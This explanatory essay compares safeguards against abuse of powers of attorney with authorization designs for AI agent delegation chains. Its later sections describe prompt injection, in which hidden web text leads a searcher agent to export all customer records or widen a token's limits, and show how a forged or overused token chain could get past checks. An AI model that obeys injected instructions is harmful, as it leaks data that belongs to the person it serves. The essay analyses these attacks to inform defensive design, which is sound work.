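Ruth's simplest protection is to grant Daniel less authority. If her document covers only the sale of a house, the bank will refuse to let him move her savings. But people often sign a durable power to prepare for an illness, and they can't predict what they will need. If Ruth leaves something out, her family may have to ask a court for a guardian. Some of the experts whom Keilitz and colleagues interviewed wanted statutes to restrict attorneys' powers. Others preferred documents drafted to suit each principal, which is harder when anyone can download a free form and sign it without a lawyer.

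Express grants for gifts make the principal think about the riskiest powers separately, and let banks and courts see what she allowed. Keilitz and colleagues found that many disputes arise because the document is unclear about gifts. If the document does not authorise gifts, New York courts presume that a gift is improper unless there is clear evidence that the principal intended it. The state's highest court repeated this rule in 2023. But an attorney can arrange for the document to include the grant, as Dominick did. Several of the experts thought pressure on the principal was a more pervasive problem than forged documents.

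To guard against pressure, English law requires a lasting power to include a certificate from someone who has known the principal for at least two years or has relevant professional skills. The certifier confirms that the principal understands the document and that nobody is using fraud or undue pressure. This protection depends on the certifier. *Fraudster turned will writer "should not have certified LPAs"* (Rose, 2026) describes how the Court of Protection cancelled six powers because the man who certified them, Robert Cornford, had a conviction for fraud. He had changed his name after receiving a five-year sentence, then joined the Society of Will Writers. The society did not ask applicants about previous names or about convictions old enough for the law to treat them as spent, although his was not yet spent. One principal had met him at a market stall. The court still has 24 similar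 cases to consider.

Ruth can also name people who must be notified when someone applies to register the power. If she names Leah, Leah could object before Daniel has any authority. The applicant currently has to send the notice, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, and the applicant may be Daniel himself. The notice also does not cover anything he does later.

The wait for registration can also protect the principal. In 2025–26 it averaged 45 working days, so under today's English system George Ferrara would probably have died before his nephew could use the document. This protection is partly accidental, since the delay also holds up honest attorneys in an emergency. The registration check covers the document but not the attorney's later transactions.

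Registration also lets banks find out that a court has removed an attorney, if the register is accurate and they can consult it. Stanyer (2024), in *OPG*, complains that the Office does not keep the register up to date. *Government has 'no plans' to update online service* (Today's Wills and Probate) reports that 1.4 million lasting powers do not work with the online service that banks use.

### Safeguards while the attorney acts

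If Ruth requires Daniel and Leah to act together, neither can empty her account alone. This is one of the few safeguards that can prevent a loss instead of revealing it. It gives no protection if they collude, or if the document lets each act alone, as Ferrara's did. It can also slow decisions that the principal needs. The Office of the Public Guardian describes a case in which a care home served an eviction notice because the attorneys had not paid the fees. They were overwhelmed by the decision whether to sell the principal's house and could not agree. The Office found no abuse and helped them arrange to pay later against the value of the house.

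A bank is better placed than anyone else to notice a suspicious pattern. Keilitz and colleagues' experts gave the example of frequent cash withdrawals where one would expect cheques to a care home or a shop. If the bank delays a payment while it makes enquiries, it can stop the money from leaving, and if it reports its suspicion, a public agency can look at the rest of the attorney's conduct. But the bank doesn't see the reason for a payment, and the care home case shows how easily an innocent muddle can look like theft. American banks also risk a penalty under the Uniform Act for refusing a power of attorney, unless they report the suspected abuse.

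### Safeguards after the money has gone

Daniel must keep records, and someone who demands his accounts can compare them with Ruth's needs. But it is hard to find someone who both suspects abuse and has the right to demand accounts. According to Keilitz and colleagues, one state's public guardian could not demand accounts itself and had to go through a judge or another agency. Its lawyers were reluctant to do so because they feared complaints and sanctions.

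Courts often lacked a standard format for checking the accounts they did receive. One Colorado court had reportedly drafted an order requiring bank statements, a list of assets and a statement of every gift to the attorney or the attorney's family. The experts suggested a deadline of 30 days.

An attorney with something to hide might not comply. In another of the Office's cases, a local authority suspected attorneys of neglecting a principal and making large gifts from the principal's money. The attorneys did not provide accounts, so the Office got the evidence from financial institutions and found the principal in debt. The principal had also suffered serious injuries. The Court of Protection cancelled both powers and appointed a deputy.

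The court can suspend or remove an attorney, and Sackman said it can also freeze bank accounts, but cases are slow. Investigations now take 198 working days on average, against a target of 70. The court's final order then comes an average of 161 working days later, or 72 if the attorney agrees to an order in advance. An attorney who disputes the case can therefore keep the power for well over a year unless the court suspends it, whereas Dominick needed only 18 days.

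Criminal penalties may deter some attorneys and punish others, but they too depend on someone discovering the abuse. Prosecution is also difficult because the victim may not remember what she agreed to, and the document appears to permit the transfer.

Few of these judgments rest on measured outcomes. Keilitz and colleagues collected expert opinion. The Office counts what happens after somebody complains, so its figures don't show how many attorneys a safeguard deterred. They also can't show whether registration works, because every lasting power in use is registered, which leaves no unregistered ones in use to compare. The American agencies in the 2013 study did not keep the counts needed for that comparison.

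### More supervision, or less intrusion?

Crittenden and colleagues conclude that the law should require reporting, registration or both. They argue that secrecy enables abuse. A power of attorney is a private document, and in most American states nobody outside the family has to know it exists. If relatives or an agency knew about it, they could ask questions while the principal still had money left. One judge whom Keilitz and colleagues interviewed wanted random audits of attorneys and guardians, like those tax authorities carry out.

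The main argument against closer supervision is that people sign powers of attorney to avoid it. A guardianship requires a court case, which can be expensive and contentious, and it takes the choice of decision-maker away from the person concerned. The experts in the 2013 study agreed that reforms should keep powers cheap, private and easy to make. They also worried that if honest relatives expect intrusive checks, or accusations from disgruntled siblings, fewer will agree to serve and more old people will end up with guardians.

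Many practitioners had specific objections to registration. Keilitz and colleagues list these:

- People may take a registered power for a proven one, or assume that someone monitors how the attorney uses it, and so become less likely to report a suspicion.
- If a power starts only when the principal loses capacity, registering it at that point announces her condition to the public.
- Somebody has to pay for the register, probably through fees.

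The privacy objection is weaker against the English system, which registers most powers whether or not the principal has lost capacity. Fees have not discouraged the public there either, since the Office received almost 1.6 million applications in 2025–26. The concern about false reassurance is harder to dismiss, because banks are supposed to rely on the register and it contains nothing about how an attorney behaves.

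Supervision takes much more work than registration. English deputies report to the Office every year, and the people they act for pay fees for this. There were 64,456 deputyships at the end of March 2026, and the Office took 22 working days on average to review a report, against a target of 15. The register holds about 165 times as many powers as there are deputyships. Even if attorneys are using only a tenth of them, requiring annual reports would give the Office more than 16 times as many to review as it has now. Random audits would cost far less, but auditors need a list of powers to choose from, so American states would have to introduce registration first.

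It is also unclear how much supervision reduces abuse. The Office's yearly totals combine concerns about deputies, who report every year, with concerns about attorneys, who don't. Publishing separate rates could help answer the question, but the comparison would be imperfect because a court chooses deputies, often for people whose families are already in dispute or who have no suitable relative.

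### Reform in England and Wales

The government has chosen to strengthen registration instead of supervising attorneys. The UK Parliament's *Powers of Attorney Act 2023* (2023) makes four main changes:

- Regulations can require identity checks on the people involved, and the Public Guardian must refuse to register a power that fails them unless a court orders otherwise.
- The Public Guardian, not the applicant, will notify the principal, the attorneys and anyone whom the principal has named.
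- People and organisations with no role in the document will be able to object formally to its registration. Sackman gave local authorities and the police as examples.
- An electronic entry in the register will be sufficient proof of what a power contains.

In a letter to the MP Fabian Hamilton, the Ministry of Justice said banks would be able to check this single record in real time and see changes such as the removal of an attorney. That would solve the problem of outdated paper copies. Having the Public Guardian send the notices would prevent a dishonest applicant from leaving someone out.

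These changes mostly concern how people make powers of attorney and how others check them. An identity check would stop a stranger from posing as Ruth, but it would not stop Daniel, who uses his own identity. It also might not have exposed Cornford, who had changed his name, unless it covered previous names and convictions.

Almost none of this is in use. One minor provision has let chartered legal executives, a type of lawyer, certify copies since November 2023. The changes to registration need further regulations. According to its July 2026 report, the Office was still working on the design of the new service and the legal changes needed before live testing.

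Hamilton wants to go further and regulate what happens after registration. His *Powers of Attorney Bill* (UK Parliament, 2025) would place duties on banks and care homes, require a review of the Public Guardian's investigative powers, and oblige attorneys to report a principal's death. In October 2025, Sackman pointed to existing protections, including the general duty to consumers that the financial regulator has imposed on firms since 2023. The bill was still awaiting its second reading then, and in May 2026 its current version was still the one Hamilton had introduced in January 2025.

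## How do delegation designs for AI agents compare with these systems?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out tasks for someone. Suppose Maria asks an agent, the planner, to find out why some customers have stopped ordering. The planner passes part of the job to the searcher, an agent that belongs to a market research company. The searcher uses a third agent, the exporter, to fetch contact details from the customer database at Maria's company. The database is the relying party, and it has never dealt with the exporter before.

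AI agents can form such chains during a job, and many agents exist for only one task. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, points out that OAuth is designed for applications that are registered before use, which does not suit software that starts on demand.

Text can also mislead an AI agent. If the searcher reads a web page with a hidden instruction to export every customer record, it may obey. This attack, called prompt injection, turns the searcher into a confused deputy. On the grid, a thief had to steal a proxy or break into a computer to misuse Ana's authority. With prompt injection, the attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it, and every credential in the chain is genuine.

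### What companies use now

Companies are deploying AI agents rapidly, according to Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026), a post for the US standards agency NIST. There is little systematic evidence on how those agents get their authority. Niki Niyikiza (2026), who is designing an alternative, told the OAuth working group's mailing list that an agent typically receives authority for a whole session and carries it unchanged to every tool and every other agent it uses. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) similarly says that most software for AI agents still acts with the user's own token. Neither gives a count, but the pattern is plausible because impersonation needs no changes at the relying party.

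Some systems are more careful. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026) describes one that chooses whose authority to use for each tool. It runs one query with an on-behalf-of token, so the AI agent acts as the employee, but it uses the AI agent's own identity to reach a data warehouse. A separate server sends email only after approval. The retailer Zalando has published code for *agentic-identity-broker*, a service that manages OAuth delegation and users' consent for AI agents.

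These systems rely on central servers. Reece (2026) writes in the draft *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that bearer tokens typically have permissions that are fixed at issuance, and that they give the relying party no way to verify that authority narrowed at each hop.

Many proposals aim to fix this, and Sweeney counts several dozen IETF drafts on AI agents' identity or delegation. Most are individual submissions, which anyone can post and which expire after six months unless the author renews them. The OAuth working group added AI agents acting for users to its scope in June 2026, but Flanagan (2026) warns in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that a proposal does not become an accepted standard just because the group discusses it.

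### Tokens that each holder narrows

Asor's *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (2026) proposes tokens that an AI agent can narrow and pass on without contacting a server. Niyikiza's *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (2026) proposed much the same two months earlier. In both designs, a relying party that knows the first issuer's public key can check the whole chain offline.

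This is close to SPKI in the format of modern web tokens. Asor acknowledges SPKI's influence but wrongly calls it a "standards-track ancestor"; the IETF published RFC 2693 as experimental. Niyikiza drew on macaroons and older work on capabilities. After Neil Madden (2026) suggested looking at SPKI on the mailing list, Niyikiza replied that the overlap was real and promised to read RFC 2693 "properly".

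In Maria's example, her company's authorization server signs token 0 for the planner. The planner writes token 1 for the searcher, and the searcher writes token 2 for the exporter:

| | Token 0 | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Planner | Searcher | Exporter |
| Position in the chain | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Permitted operations | `crm.*` | `crm.contacts.*` | `crm.contacts.read` |
| Most rows | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
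| Expires | 15:00 | 14:30 | 14:10 |
| Longest chain allowed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fingerprint of the token before | None | Token 0's | Token 1's |

Here `crm` stands for the customer database, and an asterisk covers everything below that point in the name. At 14:05 the exporter asks to read 1,800 contact records and presents all three tokens. Under Asor's algorithm, the database goes through eight steps and refuses the request if any of them fails:

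1. It checks the signature on every token. The signature on token 0 must fit a key that the database already trusts.
2. It computes the fingerprint of token 0 and compares it with the one in token 1. It does the same for tokens 1 and 2.
3. It checks that the positions are 0, 1 and 2, and that the last of them is below the limit of 3 in token 0.
4. It checks that each token allows no more than the one before. The operations narrow, the row ceiling goes from 5,000 to 5,000 to 2,000, and no token raises the limit on the chain's length.
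5. It checks that every token is in date and that no token expires later than the one before.
6. It checks that the exporter has signed this request with the private key tied to token 2.
7. It looks for the tokens on a saved list of revoked ones, if they refer to such a list.
8. It compares the request with token 2, which allows the exporter to read up to 2,000 contacts, and returns the records.

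Suppose hidden text on a web page leads the searcher to write a token 2 with a ceiling of 10,000 rows. The signature is valid, but token 1 allows only 5,000, so the chain fails at step 4 and the database refuses even a request for ten rows. Leaving the ceiling out would also fail, because Asor treats a missing ceiling as no limit. SPKI would instead take the smaller number and let the exporter read up to 5,000 rows. Refusing the whole chain exposes the problem at once, but it also means that one carelessly written token can stop a legitimate job.

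Suppose instead that the planner also holds a token for another task, with a ceiling of 50,000 rows and an expiry time of 18:00. Someone presents that token in place of token 0, followed by tokens 1 and 2. The chain fails at step 2 because token 1 contains the fingerprint of token 0, even though the broader token has a valid signature from the company's server and token 1 is narrower than it in every respect.

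The swap would not have raised the exporter's ceiling, since the limit in token 2 is still 2,000. But if the company had revoked token 0, the swap would have let the exporter continue. Niyikiza adds that approvals and records would then refer to the wrong task. The 2002 draft of the proxy certificate standard included a field that guarded against this kind of swap in a similar way, but the final version dropped it.

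If the exporter wrote a token 3 for another AI agent, the chain would fail at step 3 because the token's position would not be below 3. If the searcher gave token 2 an expiry time of 14:45, the chain would fail because token 1 expires at 14:30.

### Whose key must sign the next token?

SPKI combines two certificates only if the subject of one is the issuer of the next (S₁ = I₂). Asor's algorithm has no equivalent rule. Its step 1 requires a valid signature on every token but names the required key only for token 0. Both the first version, from August 2026, and the September revision have this gap.

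Suppose a thief copies token 0 from a log file but does not have the planner's private key. The thief generates a new key pair and writes a token 1 that allows 5,000 rows until 15:00, names the new key as the holder's, and includes token 0's fingerprint, which anyone with a copy can compute. The thief then signs token 1 with the new private key. The algorithm, as written, accepts this chain. Proof of possession does not prevent this because step 6 tests only the thief's own key.

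Asor probably intends the planner's key, and a careful developer would check for it. Asor's test cases for both versions include a widened ceiling, a spliced parent and an overlong chain, but not a token signed by a stranger. A verifier also needs more information than Asor's tokens contain, because they carry only a fingerprint of the holder's public key.

Niyikiza closes this gap. Each token contains its holder's full public key, and the next token must name that key as its issuer and carry a signature that verifies against it. This is SPKI's rule in a different notation.

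### Old choices in the new designs

SPKI's designers dropped a numeric limit on hops because nobody could predict the right number, but Asor and Niyikiza both brought it back. Asor suggests a low limit, such as five. Niyikiza warns that too low a limit may encourage people to reuse a broad token instead of narrowing it, which is close to the SPKI designers' objection, but argues that the limit caps how many AI agents the relying party has to trust to narrow their tokens sensibly. The limit does not restrict how many tokens a holder writes at each level. Asor leaves that to the "issuing infrastructure", though a holder who writes tokens offline need not use that infrastructure.

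The two designs use the same field names but count differently. A limit of 3 allows three tokens in Asor's design and four in Niyikiza's. They also differ when the searcher tries to forbid further hops. Niyikiza's algorithm enforces the lower limit that the searcher writes, as the proxy certificate algorithm does. Asor's step 3 checks only the limit in token 0, so a lower limit in token 1 or 2 has no effect. Asor wants the designs to converge, which would require settling details like these.

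RFC 3820 left the language of restrictions open, and restricted proxies stayed rare. Both new designs start with a short list of restriction types, such as a maximum or a set of permitted values, and a relying party must refuse any type it doesn't recognise. Asor began with five types, including a maximum but no minimum, and added a minimum within weeks because *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) needed one. Niyikiza has nine types, and anyone who adds another must also supply a reliable way to tell which of two restrictions is narrower.

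Niyikiza also avoids a weakness in SPKI, where a longer permission counts as narrower even if the extra word widens it. If a token restricts any input to a tool, it must list every input the caller may send. The holder can tighten those restrictions but cannot add or remove an input. A token that allows `read_file` with only a path would therefore block a call with an extra input for including subfolders.

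Both designs require proof of possession. In Niyikiza's design, the proof covers the tool's name and exact inputs, so a thief who copies a signed request cannot change the file requested. The thief could still repeat the same request for about a minute, because the recommended tolerance for clock differences is 30 seconds either way. For payments, deletions and other irreversible actions, Niyikiza requires the relying party to remember which requests it has already accepted. The relying party can still check the chain offline, but if several servers accept the same requests, they must share these records.

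Madden also noted that the holder of a narrowed macaroon cannot recover the broader one, whereas in Niyikiza's design the earlier tokens stay valid and travel with the chain. Niyikiza replied that this was deliberate, because a planner often needs to issue several narrow tokens while keeping its own authority. The exporter cannot use the planner's token without the planner's key, but anyone who steals that key can do everything the token allows until the token expires.

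For revocation, Asor recommends lifetimes of seconds or minutes for the last token in a chain. A token may also point to a status list, where its issuer can mark it as revoked. The relying party can use a saved copy of this list, so it may accept a token that has since been revoked. SPKI was stricter, refusing certificates without the current list. Niyikiza, like RFC 3820, leaves out revocation, and it relies on expiry. It recommends a maximum lifetime of 90 days but urges much shorter ones, and suggests that the last token should cover a single use of a tool.

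Chains of signed tokens are also bulky. Niyikiza estimates one to four kilobytes per token. Many web servers reject request headers above four to eight kilobytes, so Niyikiza recommends sending the chain in the request body. Hassan's design puts its chain in a header, which may limit it to small links or short chains.

### A signed history for OAuth tokens

Other designers keep the central server and improve its records. Token exchange can list earlier actors, but it does not record what each one allowed the next to do, and only the server vouches for the list. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, would add a signed record of every hop to the token. In simplified form, the record of the searcher's hop might be:

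```
from        searcher
to          exporter
time        14:02
scope       contacts.read
summary     fetch contact details for lapsed customers
signed by   authorization server, searcher
```

The searcher asks the server for a token for the exporter. The server checks that the request stays within the searcher's authority, signs the record and puts it in the new token with the records of earlier hops. The existing "act" field still names the current actor, which must match the newest record.

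This resembles two earlier approaches to recording a delegation's history. The KDC writes the list of services in a Kerberos ticket, and the designers of proxy certificates considered having each receiver sign a statement of acceptance. Liu and colleagues have the delegating party sign instead, so the searcher could not later deny delegating to the exporter, and an intruder in the server could not forge a step in the chain.

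This protection matters because the server can be wrong about who delegated to whom. Sweeney cites a flaw reported to the OAuth mailing list in February 2026. A compromised service could send the server a subject token from one delegation and an actor token from another, and the server would sign a token describing a chain that never existed.

But Liu and colleagues require the server's signature and only recommend the giver's. An intruder in the server could leave out the giver's signature, and a relying party that accepts records without one would not detect the forgery. The giver's signature also shows only which key approved the hop, so it is still valid if an AI agent signed after following a hidden instruction.

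The design also lets the server pause to ask Maria for approval. If the searcher wants to delegate to an AI agent for the first time, do something risky, or cross into another organisation, the server can return a web address where she approves or rejects the request, and the searcher then tries again. None of the older computer systems had such a step in the middle of a chain, though Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow can pass back a request for a fresh login.

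### Crossing between organisations

The proposal closest to publication is also the least specific to AI agents. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe how a program in one organisation can get a token for a service in another. Suppose the planner needs a report that the research company stores:

1. The planner finds the address of the research company's authorization server.
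2. It gives its current token to the server at Maria's company and asks for a grant addressed to the other server.
3. Maria's company's server signs the grant. In the example that Schwenkschuster and colleagues give, it lasts 60 seconds.
4. The planner presents the grant to the research company's server.
5. That server checks the signature with the public key of Maria's company, applies its own rules and issues an access token.
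6. The planner uses this token to fetch the report.

The two companies have to agree in advance, because the research company's server must trust the other company's key and be able to identify Maria. Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend addressing each grant to only one server, so the research company's server cannot use it at a third company.

This carries Maria's identity across the boundary, but it does not guarantee attenuation. Either server can add, remove or change details when it writes the next credential, and the research company decides what its own token allows. Liu and colleagues suggest putting their signed records in the grant, so the second server can check what happened before the request arrived.

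### A server that keeps the real tokens

Sweeney objects to giving AI agents usable tokens. In Sweeney's design, Maria stores her OAuth tokens in a vault on a delegation server, and the AI agent holds only a narrow token for that server, tied to the agent's own key. To read a file, the agent asks the delegation server, which checks the request, uses Maria's real token and sends back only the file. Because the agent never holds Maria's tokens, it cannot leak them even if someone misleads it.

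Because every request passes through the server, the server can immediately cancel Maria's delegation and everything that followed from it. A relying party that checks chains offline may be using an old status list. The design shares the drawbacks of other central servers. The file service also presumably sees Maria's ordinary token, so only the delegation server's log would show that an AI agent was involved.

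Asor describes the two approaches as halves of one design. A server that takes part in every hop already has the information that an offline relying party must reconstruct from the chain.

### Status, tests and use

As of early December 2026, only one of these designs is on its way to becoming a standard:

| Design | Latest version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Schwenkschuster and colleagues | July 2026 | Approved as a proposed standard, awaiting publication |
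| Asor | September 2026 | Individual draft, expires 7 March 2027 |
| Hassan | September 2026 | Individual draft, expires 6 March 2027 |
| Sweeney | July 2026 | Individual draft, expires 29 January 2027 |
| Niyikiza | June 2026 | Individual draft, expires 17 December 2026 |
| Liu and colleagues | June 2026 | Individual draft, expires 8 December 2026 |

Software for carrying authorization from one organisation to another already exists. The IETF's approval notice for *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* lists implementations by Okta, Auth0, Ping Identity and the open-source login server Keycloak. The notice gives no adoption figures, and such figures would not measure use by AI agents specifically, because the method also serves people and automated build systems.

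The evidence for chains that holders narrow themselves comes from tests. Niyikiza's company, Tenuo, has written an implementation and is using automated tools to check the rules for comparing restrictions. One tool searched every case with up to eight restrictions and eight values and found none in which a token that passed the comparison allowed more than its parent. This is good evidence for the rules, which Niyikiza considers the novel part of the design, but Niyikiza describes the verification as still in progress. Asor has published a library and test cases without reporting results.

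Neither Asor nor Niyikiza reports a working deployment, a measurement of speed or a trial with AI agents that attackers were trying to mislead. SPKI was in a stronger position in 1999, with a published theory that others could analyse, but it still found few users. The new designs do have the advantage of building on tokens and signatures that web developers already use. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying AI agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's latest meeting, in San Francisco, and that much of the discussion was about problems standards groups had worked on for decades.

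### Misuse within the limits

A valid chain shows that the exporter may read contact records, but not that Maria's task requires it to. If hidden text leads the searcher to request the contacts of every large customer instead of those who stopped ordering, the request still passes all eight steps. Ruth's bank faces the same problem when Daniel presents a genuine power of attorney.

The limits can also be looser than they appear, because Asor's algorithm keeps no record of earlier requests and so applies the ceiling in token 2 to each request separately. Between 14:05 and 14:10, the exporter could make ten requests for 2,000 rows each and collect 20,000, four times the company's ceiling in token 0. The searcher could also write tokens for any number of exporters.

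Niyikiza concedes that the tokens do not control which permitted actions an AI agent chooses, in what order, or how often, and that a relying party cannot tell from the chain when an agent overuses its permissions. An AI agent in the middle of the chain could also narrow a token in a way that suits an attacker. Asor claims only that prompt injection cannot give an AI agent authority that its parent lacked. It can still redirect the authority that the agent has.

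One response is to make the tokens narrower. If the planner already has a list of the 40 customers who stopped ordering, it can name them in token 1, and a hidden instruction then can't extend the search to others. But the planner often doesn't have such a list before it delegates, as Ana's unpredictable jobs showed. A relying party can also count usage against a limit. Neuman's proxies for Kerberos allowed spending quotas in 1993, and Sweeney's permissions can include rate limits, which a server can enforce if it receives every request.

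Niyikiza also suggests logs and monitoring. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues enforce permissions when an AI agent calls a tool. Niyikiza cites this work as evidence that some security properties can be proved even for software that text can mislead. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that each step in the chain should explicitly transfer responsibility as well as authority.

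The remaining safeguard is human approval, which Liu and colleagues include in their design. It would help Maria if she recognised that a request had nothing to do with her question. But the record doesn't have to include a summary of what the exporter will do, and if the searcher supplies one, Maria may be reading a description written by the AI agent that the attacker misled.
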